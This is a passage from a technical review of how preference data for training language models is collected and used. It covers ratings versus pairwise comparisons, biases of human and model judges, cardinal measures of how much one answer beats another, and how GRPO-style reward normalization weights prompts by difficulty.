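Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4 percent of pairs, but they favored opposite answers on only 14.2 percent. In the other 45 percent, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, so ties account for about three-quarters of the disagreement. Many of these ties probably come from the rating scale, because people gave a large share of answers the top score of 7, and two such answers tie even if one is slightly better.

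Even excluding ties, ratings and comparisons produced different winners 34 percent of the time. These conflicts were concentrated among answers of similar quality. The annotators' comments suggest that the two formats drew their attention to different qualities. In one example, people who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the dense answer down. But the paper also describes dense answers tending to do better in ratings, so there is probably no general rule.

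People also disagree with each other when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority view of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, giving half credit when only one side called the answers equal. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45/2, or 63.1 percent. Changing the format therefore caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotators, which makes the 59.4 percent figure much less alarming.

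The evaluation format can still affect which training method looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the reward model trained on ratings raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points, and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers separately, the clear advantage of training on comparisons disappeared, with gains of 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons. With 553 prompts, that gap is too small to show that training on ratings was better.

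### Irrelevant features and close comparisons

Comparisons can exaggerate superficial differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four Llama and Qwen models as judges. Each judge evaluated pairs of answers in two ways, by comparing them directly and by scoring each separately from 1 to 7. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a different tone without changing its facts, and checked whether the rewritten answer won.

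| Change to the losing answer | Preferences reversed in comparisons | Preferences reversed in separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering and agreeable | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Scores can have a low rate of reversals and still be inaccurate. A judge that gave every answer a 5, for example, would never reverse a preference. The scores were much less sensitive than the comparisons. For pairs of equally good answers, separate scores tied 85 to 93 percent of the time, while the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons, even though the instructions allowed ties.

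A further test shows that the scores did reflect quality. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. One answer followed all three, and the other broke at least one. When the answers were similar in tone, both comparisons and separate scores generally identified the better one. When the worse answer was more assertive and broke only one or two instructions, comparisons became much less accurate, but separate scores lost little accuracy.

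This is strong evidence for scoring answers separately when there is a clear checklist, because a judge can count paragraphs without seeing another answer. It is weaker evidence for scoring explanations or poems that way, since they have no such checklist. The study had no human judges, and its main test had no correct answers, so some reversals may have been reasonable responses to a better tone.

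Irrelevant factors also influence people's side-by-side comparisons. Thomas and his coauthors showed 1,000 untrained judges two pages of search results that differed only in background color. One was white and the other a bright green that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32 percent preferred it, compared with 21 percent when it was on the right. Among experienced judges who compared more ordinary pages, being on the left increased a page's share by only about 2 percent.

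Random inconsistency is a smaller problem than a bias of this kind. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models the same 29 comparisons 50 times each and found that 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and when the judges scored them separately, the average gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, close answers should produce inconsistent verdicts, and a 50–50 split correctly indicates equal rewards. Inconsistency becomes a problem when a researcher asks once and treats the verdict as certain. In this experiment, it took an average of 11 repetitions to have a 95 percent chance of getting the same majority verdict as all 50 trials.

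*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues similarly that the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. Putting two almost equally good answers in the wrong order does little harm. A preference for assertive answers is more serious because it pushes every verdict toward the more assertive answer, so repeating the comparison does not remove it.

### Earlier scores and fixed opponents

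Two studies from 2026 show that the wrong reference point can distort both ratings and comparisons. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores, with average drops of 0.03 to 0.71 points. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

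This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. On one writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, but the size of that score made almost no difference. On a summarizing task, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27, which looks more like anchoring. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so it is unknown whether a high one would have raised the results. Nothing in the prompts indicated that the scores were random, and a real failing score would have been some evidence of a flaw.

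This is still a practical problem, because a second opinion adds little if it follows the first. The researchers also tested 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabeled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of the errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included the earlier label and presented the task as a revision. Instructions to ignore earlier results helped in a related classification test but did not reduce the overall drop on the summarizing task. Step-by-step reasoning increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Where the earlier score has no legitimate use, leaving it out of the prompt is the simplest solution.

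In a comparison, the reference point is the opponent. Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so popular benchmarks compare each model with a single fixed one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 22 models as the fixed opponent on 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all possible pairings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 21 were when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. The correlation with a ranking based on human votes was also lower with o3, at 0.32 compared with 0.51 for Gemma.

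When o3 was the common opponent, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those results don't show which of the losing models is better. A very weak opponent causes the same problem, because every model beats it. Comparing every model with one opponent is in effect rating answers on a scale with very few grades, and with o3 as the opponent, most answers got the lowest grade. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that a benchmark using o3 this way would need 1,372 prompts to detect that one model is better than another 55 percent of the time.

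### Remedies and what they assume

The easiest remedy for sequence effects is to show each rater the responses in a different random order. Mathur and colleagues recommend this because the errors then differ from rater to rater and tend to cancel in the average. It works well if several people rate each response. If only one person does, each score is as wrong as before, but the errors are no longer tied to particular responses, so a reward model can partly average them out over a large data set.

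Random order also helps with gradual changes over a session. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that the last tweet in a batch of 50 was 4.5 percentage points less likely to be labeled "offensive" than the first. They suspected fatigue but could not test this, because everyone who labeled a batch saw the tweets in the same order. A separate random order for each person would have spread the effect evenly over the tweets, though it would not have reduced any fatigue. For comparisons, the equivalent is to show each answer equally often in each position.

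Standardizing subtracts each rater's average score and divides by that rater's standard deviation, which removes differences in how harsh raters are and how much of the scale they use. But it assumes that all raters saw items with a similar average and spread of quality. Suppose two people use the scale in exactly the same way, but one sees answers that deserve 7, 8 and 9, and the other sees answers that deserve 3, 4 and 5. After standardization, both sets become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the answer that deserved a 5 now scores well above the answer that deserved a 7.

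Assigning answers to raters at random makes this less likely, but only if each rater sees enough answers. The average quality of a batch typically differs from the overall average by about a third of the standard deviation among answers when the batch has 10 answers, and by a tenth when it has 100. Standardization also makes a rating context-relative, because an answer's score now depends on which other answers the rater saw.

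Developers can measure how harshly each rater scores by giving everyone some of the same answers, called calibration items. If a rater scores these two points below their accepted values, the developer can add two points to the rater's other scores. This assumes that the accepted values are right and that the rater is equally harsh on everything else. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach, which defines each point on the scale with a concrete example. This works only if raters can tell which example a new answer most resembles.

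Badly chosen examples can make ratings worse. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and compared the results with the reviewers' scores. When the model rated papers from 1 to 10 without examples, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the reviewers' scores. When the prompt included three similar papers with known scores, the correlation fell to 0.37, and the model overrated papers by an average of 2.5 points, up from 2.1. They think the main reason is that the examples covered too little of the scale.

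They also tried joint display, in which the model saw five papers together and scored them all. This assumes that each group contains a fair mixture of good and bad papers, and it lets the other papers influence each score, as decoys can. It made little difference here. The correlation was 0.39, and the model overrated papers by 2.0 points on average.

Pairwise comparisons ordered the papers about as well as plain ratings did, with a correlation of 0.41. Plain ratings put almost every paper at 6 or above, so they identified only 4 percent of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while comparisons, once converted to a 10-point scale, identified 66 percent. Huang and Zhou found that this advantage came from the position of the cutoff. In a larger test with all 11,513 scored submissions, they moved each method's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers had.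 Plain ratings then agreed with the reviewers slightly better than comparisons did, and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. This correction assumes that the true share of weak papers is known. Neither method was accurate enough to be useful, since rejecting every paper would have been right more often.

Another option is to train a judge to be consistent across formats. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a language model when its separate scores and pairwise verdicts agree. This could reduce contradictions like those in Bansal's data, but it assumes that agreement is a sign of accuracy, and a judge could also be consistent because it wrongly favors assertive answers in both formats.

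## Can comparisons show how much better one answer is than another?

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models that differ on three prompts. On a medical question, model B makes a dangerous error that model A avoids. On the other two prompts, B's answers are slightly better written. B wins two of the three comparisons, so a developer who counts wins will choose the model that gives dangerous advice.

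Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. Comparisons are ordinal feedback, which shows only which answer is better, while cardinal feedback also shows by how much. If fixing the medical error is worth 100 units and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A leads 100 to 0.4.

Training involves similar trade-offs, because one network answers every prompt and the KL penalty limits how much training can change it. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the comparisons was higher at the end than at the start. Some of those comparisons may have been mislabeled, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often improving one answer makes another worse.

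### What the impossibility theorem proves

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always pick the developer's most preferred model if its only data are comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Any such algorithm fails for at least one combination of preferences and models that training could produce, no matter how many of these comparisons it has.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer values A's advantage at 3 and B's at 1, and so prefers A overall. Another values A's advantage at 1 and B's at 3, and so prefers B. The developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they would label every comparison the same way. An algorithm given these labels must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the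 model they don't prefer.

Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because two different sets of preferences produce the same data. The relative importance of two prompts affects which policy is best, but each prompt's unknown constant c(x) does not.

The theorem shows that ordinal methods must fail in some cases, but not how often they fail in practice. It does not apply when a single feasible model gives the best answer to every prompt, because there is then nothing to trade off. It also assumes that labels contain no errors, and errors turn out to be informative. It covers only comparisons within a prompt, but the answer to a comparison across prompts, such as "Would you rather fix the medical answer or the poem?", would settle the example.

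### Strength inferred from how often people agree

The Bradley–Terry model gets around the theorem by assuming that people make fewer errors when the gap between two answers is larger, so an answer that wins more often must be better by a larger amount. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that if one person's choices follow the model, enough repeated comparisons will recover the size of every gap.

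Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose one answer over another is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. An answer with an obvious spelling mistake loses nearly every time to the same answer without it, and so does an answer with dangerous medical advice to an accurate one. If each loses 99 percent of the time, the gap is 4.6 for both pairs in the Bradley–Terry model. Choice frequency measures how reliably people can tell which answer is better, and they can do this very reliably even when the difference hardly matters.

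Most preference data sets also have only one label per pair, which can't show how often annotators would prefer one answer to the other. A reward model can still learn something about the strength of a preference by generalizing from similar pairs. If annotators choose longer explanations over shorter ones 70 percent of the time across thousands of prompts, the model can learn to score longer explanations modestly higher. But the difference in scores depends on which pairs the model treats as similar, and it still measures how much annotators agree rather than how much better one answer is.

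Pooling choices from different people causes a further loss. Gölz and his coauthors measure it as the ratio of the best possible policy's average benefit to that of the policy a method selects. Suppose each user makes one comparison, and a user facing the largest possible difference in benefit picks the better answer 99.3 percent of the time. Then, for any method, there is some population in which the best policy provides at least 2.5 times the average benefit of the one selected, even with unlimited data. A method based on the maximal lottery, described earlier, comes close to this limit. Standard RLHF can do much worse, especially when the policy has to stay near a reference model. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

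### Asking what an improvement is worth

To address this, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. Economists have long used such questions to measure how strongly people want something. Dollar values can also be added, which trade-offs require, so one $5 improvement is worth as much as five $1 improvements.

They hired five labelers to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and from a data set released by Anthropic. For each pair, the labeler chose the better answer and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 judgments, and the labelers reported that choosing and naming a price took about 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone. In one randomly chosen example of a high price, the worse answer was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In an example of a low price, both answers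 explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal.

The researchers then fit rewards whose gaps match the payments. If w is the payment for moving from answer a to answer b, training minimizes the average of

(r(x, b) − r(x, a) − w)².

They prove that this finds the most preferred model if the payments are accurate and cover every pair. Most of their experiments use cardinal DPO, their name for a version of DPO with the same squared error.

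On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO predicted the payments with 55.92 percent less squared error than ordinary DPO. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only cardinal DPO had trained on payments. It would have an advantage even if it had learned only the size of a typical payment. A fairer test would first convert ordinary DPO's gaps into dollars as accurately as possible. Whitfill and Slocum also note that the payments do not follow the logistic distribution, and count this against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model describes random variation in judgments of a single pair, and does not restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

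The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favored the model labelers preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 92 percent of the time and ordinary DPO 33 percent. However, labelers chose a model after pricing the individual answers and may have tried to be consistent with those prices. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

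In a simulation, a reward model supplied the exact gaps between answers for training and then scored the results. Cardinal DPO got 50 percent more reward than ordinary DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Knowing exactly how much better one answer is than another is therefore very useful, but human labelers cannot provide that information. The gains were smaller with the real payments.

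| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

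We would expect this pattern if payments directed training toward important differences and away from style. But both methods were barely better than chance at favoring the preferred answer, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. On the unweighted measure, cardinal DPO led by 15 points with a weaker penalty and tied with a stronger one. Cardinal DPO led on the payment-weighted measure every time. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the difference is between roughly 30 wins and 19.

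### How far to trust the prices

The labelers never paid the prices they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments. If people overstate every price by the same factor, the relative sizes stay correct. The relative sizes become wrong if people exaggerate more for some topics, for example because a high price for a safety fix sounds responsible. A healthy labeler also has to imagine what accurate medical advice is worth to someone who is ill.

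A dollar may also mean different things to different labelers, so the researchers divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is preferred. But the theorem applies only when every reward is multiplied by the same constant, and dividing two labelers' payments by different constants changes how much their items count relative to each other. Suppose one labeler sees medical questions, with payments that typically vary by $20, and another sees small talk, with payments that typically vary by $2. After the division, a $20 correction and a $2 rewording both count as 1.

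Assigning items at random would make the batches similar. The only remaining assumption would be that all labelers care equally about quality. Each training item had only one labeler, though, so there is no way to check this assumption by comparing different labelers' prices for the same item.

When two groups of annotators differ in how widely they spread their preference scores, the reason can be hard to identify. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means "much better". One company's annotators judged general, science and coding prompts and often gave strong verdicts, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. Another company's annotators judged multilingual prompts and more often chose "slightly better", with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The researchers suggest that the first company may have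 trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers really were closer. Rescaling the scores to the same spread would correct the data if training caused the difference, but would distort them if the answers really were closer.

Irrelevant numbers can also influence the prices people will pay, much as a search judge's first rating influenced later ones. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy one of the products. Students with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107 percent more than the other students, depending on the product. Later replications have found weaker effects,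 so these percentages are probably too high as a general guide.

The students still agreed about which products were better. For example, more than 95 percent valued a cordless keyboard above a trackball. The table compares the 20 percent of students with the lowest numbers to the 20 percent with the highest.

| | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
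| Keyboard minus trackball | $7.45 | $29.46 |
| Keyboard divided by trackball | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The dollar value of upgrading from a trackball to a keyboard nearly quadrupled, while the ratio of the two prices hardly changed. If an anchor multiplies all of a labeler's prices by about the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes the anchor's effect, which is a good argument for the correction despite its other problems. The correction does not remove the effect of an anchor that changes from item to item, such as a price mentioned in the prompt. For some items, Whitfill and Slocum avoided dollars by setting a reference improvement at 1 and asking how the others compared, but the answers depend on the choice of reference.

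### Grades and margins

Grades are a simpler way than prices to record how strongly someone prefers an answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators said whether the winning answer was slightly better, better or much better, coded as 1, 2 and 3. The table shows several ways to use such a grade in training. In it, d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, and the number m and the probability p both depend on the grade.

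| Method | Loss for one comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log σ(d) | Ignores the grade |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | Requires a lead larger by m for the same loss |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | Counts the comparison m times |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | Aims for the gap at which a share p would choose the winner |

Scaling can change which answer comes out ahead. Suppose 60 of 100 people find answer A slightly better and the other 40 find answer B much better. Ordinary training puts A ahead by 0.41. Scaled training counts each "much better" vote three times, so B gets 120 votes to A's 60 and comes out ahead by 0.69. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better", which the annotators were not asked.

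The researchers trained reward models on the same graded data and tested them on RewardBench, which checks only whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The ordinary and margin methods both scored 91.5 percent, and the scaled method scored 92.7 percent. These results can show whether using preference strength helps a model rank answers correctly, but not whether the model has learned which differences matter most.

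People also find it hard to agree on grades. Raw agreement between the annotators was a moderate 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner, but selecting for agreement is bound to raise it. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that grades carry some information. Ten people repeated 75 judgments after three days. They favored the same answer again in 74 percent of the cases they had first called "much better" and 59 percent of those they had called "slightly better", though with so few judgments the difference could be chance.

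*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing m by hand by learning what each grade means from the data. Its model adds random noise to the reward gap and assigns a grade according to where the total falls among a series of thresholds. If "better" begins at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, a true gap of 2 produces "much better" 27 percent of the time and "better" 35 percent. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together. The predicted grade was within one step of the annotator's about 85 percent of the time, which is a lenient standard. The method also needs a penalty on large values, because the grades alone do not fix a unit. If every gap already falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by ten keeps it there.

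Other methods take the margin from the model itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters, and sets a larger margin when the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred reply than to the rejected one. It ranked replies 13 percent better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but it also generated extra training data, which may account for part of the gain. Such a margin measures the model's confidence, so it may not be large when the rejected answer is fluent but contains a dangerous error, because the model can assign that answer a high probability too.

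### Comparing one improvement with another

People can also show how much better one answer is than another without giving numbers or grades, by saying which of two improvements is larger. Suppose they judge the step from a bad answer to a passable one to be as large as the step from the passable answer to a good one. The step from bad to good must then be twice as large as either. With a rich enough set of such judgments, the order of the differences determines every reward once a zero and a unit are chosen. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) draws on this classical result.

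ResponseRank sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward gaps to follow that order. When the evidence of strength comes from individual behavior, the method ranks each person's comparisons separately, so it doesn't need to assume that everyone uses the same scale. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three sources of evidence on a data set with four judgments per pair. Using agreement between annotators raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points. Using the strength that annotators reported raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications, which obscured how long the choice took.

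Agreement helps a reward model put answers in the right order, which is what the benchmark tests, but Whitfill and Slocum's objection still applies. Agreement measures how often people choose one answer over another, so an obvious spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error would still count as equally serious.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask an annotator which of two preferences is stronger, including when they concern different prompts. The impossibility theorem leaves out this information. During training, the reward gap of the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. With GPT-4.1 as the annotator, the resulting model beat one trained with ordinary DPO on 62 percent of prompts, compared with 57 percent for a model whose margins came from numerical scores. A reward model judged the results and no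 people supplied labels, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably people can answer such questions.

A few judgments of this kind may not be enough to show which model is better overall. If the medical fix in the opening example were worth only 0.3 and each stylistic improvement still 0.2, people would correctly judge the medical fix to be larger than either stylistic improvement, yet model B would be better overall, by 0.4 to 0.3. To learn this, a developer would need further comparisons, such as one between the medical fix and a single improvement known to be worth as much as both stylistic ones together.

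Prices, grades and rankings of differences are cardinal, or can become so, but they are still relative because they describe the step from one answer to another. A price of $5 might describe the step from a terrible answer to a poor one or from a good answer to an excellent one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave annotators one absolute option, "neither response is valid", for pairs in which both answers were too bad to compare, but the researchers excluded those judgments from the training data.

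## What does normalizing rewards do to reinforcement learning?

Normalizing rewards during training can remove information about how much better one answer is than another. Most algorithms subtract an average from the rewards, which does almost no harm. Many also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes which prompts the policy learns most from and can make a trivial difference between answers count as much as a large one.

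### Why a baseline leaves the gradient alone

The average reward for a prompt is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. A small change to the policy's parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards. The gradient of J, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest, is therefore Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), this equals the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over the policy's own responses. An algorithm can estimate it by sampling responses and pushing up the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward.

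If the algorithm subtracts a baseline b from every reward, the gradient changes by

−b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b Σ ∇π(y) = −b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline may differ from prompt to prompt, so it can absorb the constant c(x) that comparisons never reveal. It must not depend on the response, though. A baseline that was higher for longer responses would not cancel, and it would teach the policy to write less.

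The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, with rewards 102 and 101, and the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the better response. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, sampling the better response moves the parameter by 51, and sampling the worse one moves it by −50.5. These updates average 0.25, but it takes a great many samples to estimate that average accurately. With a baseline of 101.5, the update is 0.25 for either response.

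A simple baseline is the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt. If the algorithm samples G responses and compares each with the mean of the other G − 1, the baseline does not depend on the response it is subtracted from, and the argument above applies exactly. This method is called RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out. Many algorithms use the mean μ of the whole group instead, which includes the response being scored. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof that this hardly matters. Let R be a response's reward and b the mean of the others. Then μ = (R + (G − 1)b) / G, and so

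R − μ = ((G − 1) / G) × (R − b).

Including a response's own reward in the group mean only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

A group mean is a cruder baseline in long conversations. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to pursue goals over many turns. The fifth turn may be a negotiation in one sample and an apology in another. They show mathematically that a single group-level baseline adds variance whenever such situations differ in value, and they instead train a second network to predict the remaining reward at each point in the conversation.

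### Clipping, PopArt and whitening

Researchers were rescaling rewards long before language models. DeepMind's early Atari systems clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that one learning rate would work for all the games. Clipping changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, but after clipping both are worth 1.

PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, avoids this loss within a game. It tracks the mean and spread of the returns and trains the value network on standardized targets. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that predictions in the original units stay the same. Batch whitening, a cruder method that became routine in RLHF code, subtracts the mean of the current batch of rewards or advantages and divides by their standard deviation.

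### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) standardizes within each prompt's own group of responses:

advantage = (R − μ) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of two responses with rewards 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the rewards are 0.80 and 0.81, the mean is 0.805, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are again −1 and 1. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but it is far too small to matter here.

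GRPO is most common where a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), as in mathematics and coding. If k of G answers are right, σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. A right answer has an advantage of √((G − k) / k), and a wrong one has −√(k / (G − k)). The table shows the results for eight answers. Update size is how far the whole group pushes the policy away from the typical wrong answer and toward the typical right one.

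| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Update size with division | Update size without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Bay and Yearick prove that the update size is exactly σ when rewards are divided by their standard deviation, σ, and σ² when they are not. An evenly split group has the largest update either way, but the division narrows the gap. In a group of eight, the update from a lone success is 66 percent of the update from an even split with the division, and 44 percent without it. The same percentages apply to a lone failure, which is a drawback when the checker is wrong. If the checker marks one of eight right answers wrong, that answer gets a normalized reward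 of −2.65.

### The arcsine objective

With large groups, the effect of the division has a neat description. Let p be the policy's chance of solving a prompt. With pass-fail rewards the average reward is p itself, so the expected update without division is ∇p. In a large group σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1 / √(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant by Zichen Liu and colleagues that leaves out the division, performs gradient ascent on the average of p, which is the accuracy.

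Bay and Yearick credit this reading to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), which proves a related result for training that counts a group of K answers as a success if any of them is right. Because the arcsine always rises with the success rate, the transformed and untransformed objectives have the same best solution, but training may take a different path to it.

The path matters because a model rarely solves every prompt. The derivative, which is the weight GRPO gives to a small gain in success rate, is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 4.6 at 5 or 95 percent, and 10 at 1 or 99 percent. A change to the policy might raise one prompt's success rate from 1 to 11 percent and lower another's from 60 to 45 percent. Average accuracy falls, so the change lowers Dr. GRPO's objective. On the arcsine scale, the first prompt gains 0.48 and the second loses 0.30,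 so the same change raises GRPO's objective.

Liu's group called this weighting a difficulty bias, but whether it is a defect depends on the goal. A developer who wants the model to make progress on problems it almost never solves may welcome it, but the same weighting applies to problems the model almost always solves, where there is little left to gain.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much the weighting matters in practice using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In the large-group limit, problems solved less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time contribute 13.9 percent of the total update without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the division raises their share only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

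The shift is smaller because in most groups for very hard or very easy problems, every answer gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem the policy solves 5 percent of the time, that probability is 66 percent with eight answers. Across Big-Math, it would happen in 44 percent of groups of eight and 17 percent of groups of 64. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements.

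After 150 steps in the same simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems was 99 percent with GRPO and 88 percent with Dr. GRPO. This is weak evidence for dividing by σ. Each simulated problem had its own parameter, so improving on one could not make another worse. Also, σ is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update, and larger updates alone would speed up learning.

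Silent groups can also change the balance between kinds of training data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gnani.AI built a model for English and eight Indian languages. In one experiment, a judge model scored the responses to 70 percent of the prompts, and pass-fail checkers scored the rest. The judge had to rank the responses, so its groups never tied, but 35 to 49 percent of the checkers' groups were silent and the algorithm discarded them. This changed the intended 70:30 mixture to roughly 80:20.

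### Difficulty bias without the division

Leaving out the division does not remove every effect of difficulty. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study advantages computed by only subtracting the group mean. They consider groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, since the advantages in any other group are all zero. They prove that the mean of these mixed groups is on average too high for prompts the policy solves less than half the time and too low for prompts it solves more than half the time. As a result, right answers to hard prompts get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty.

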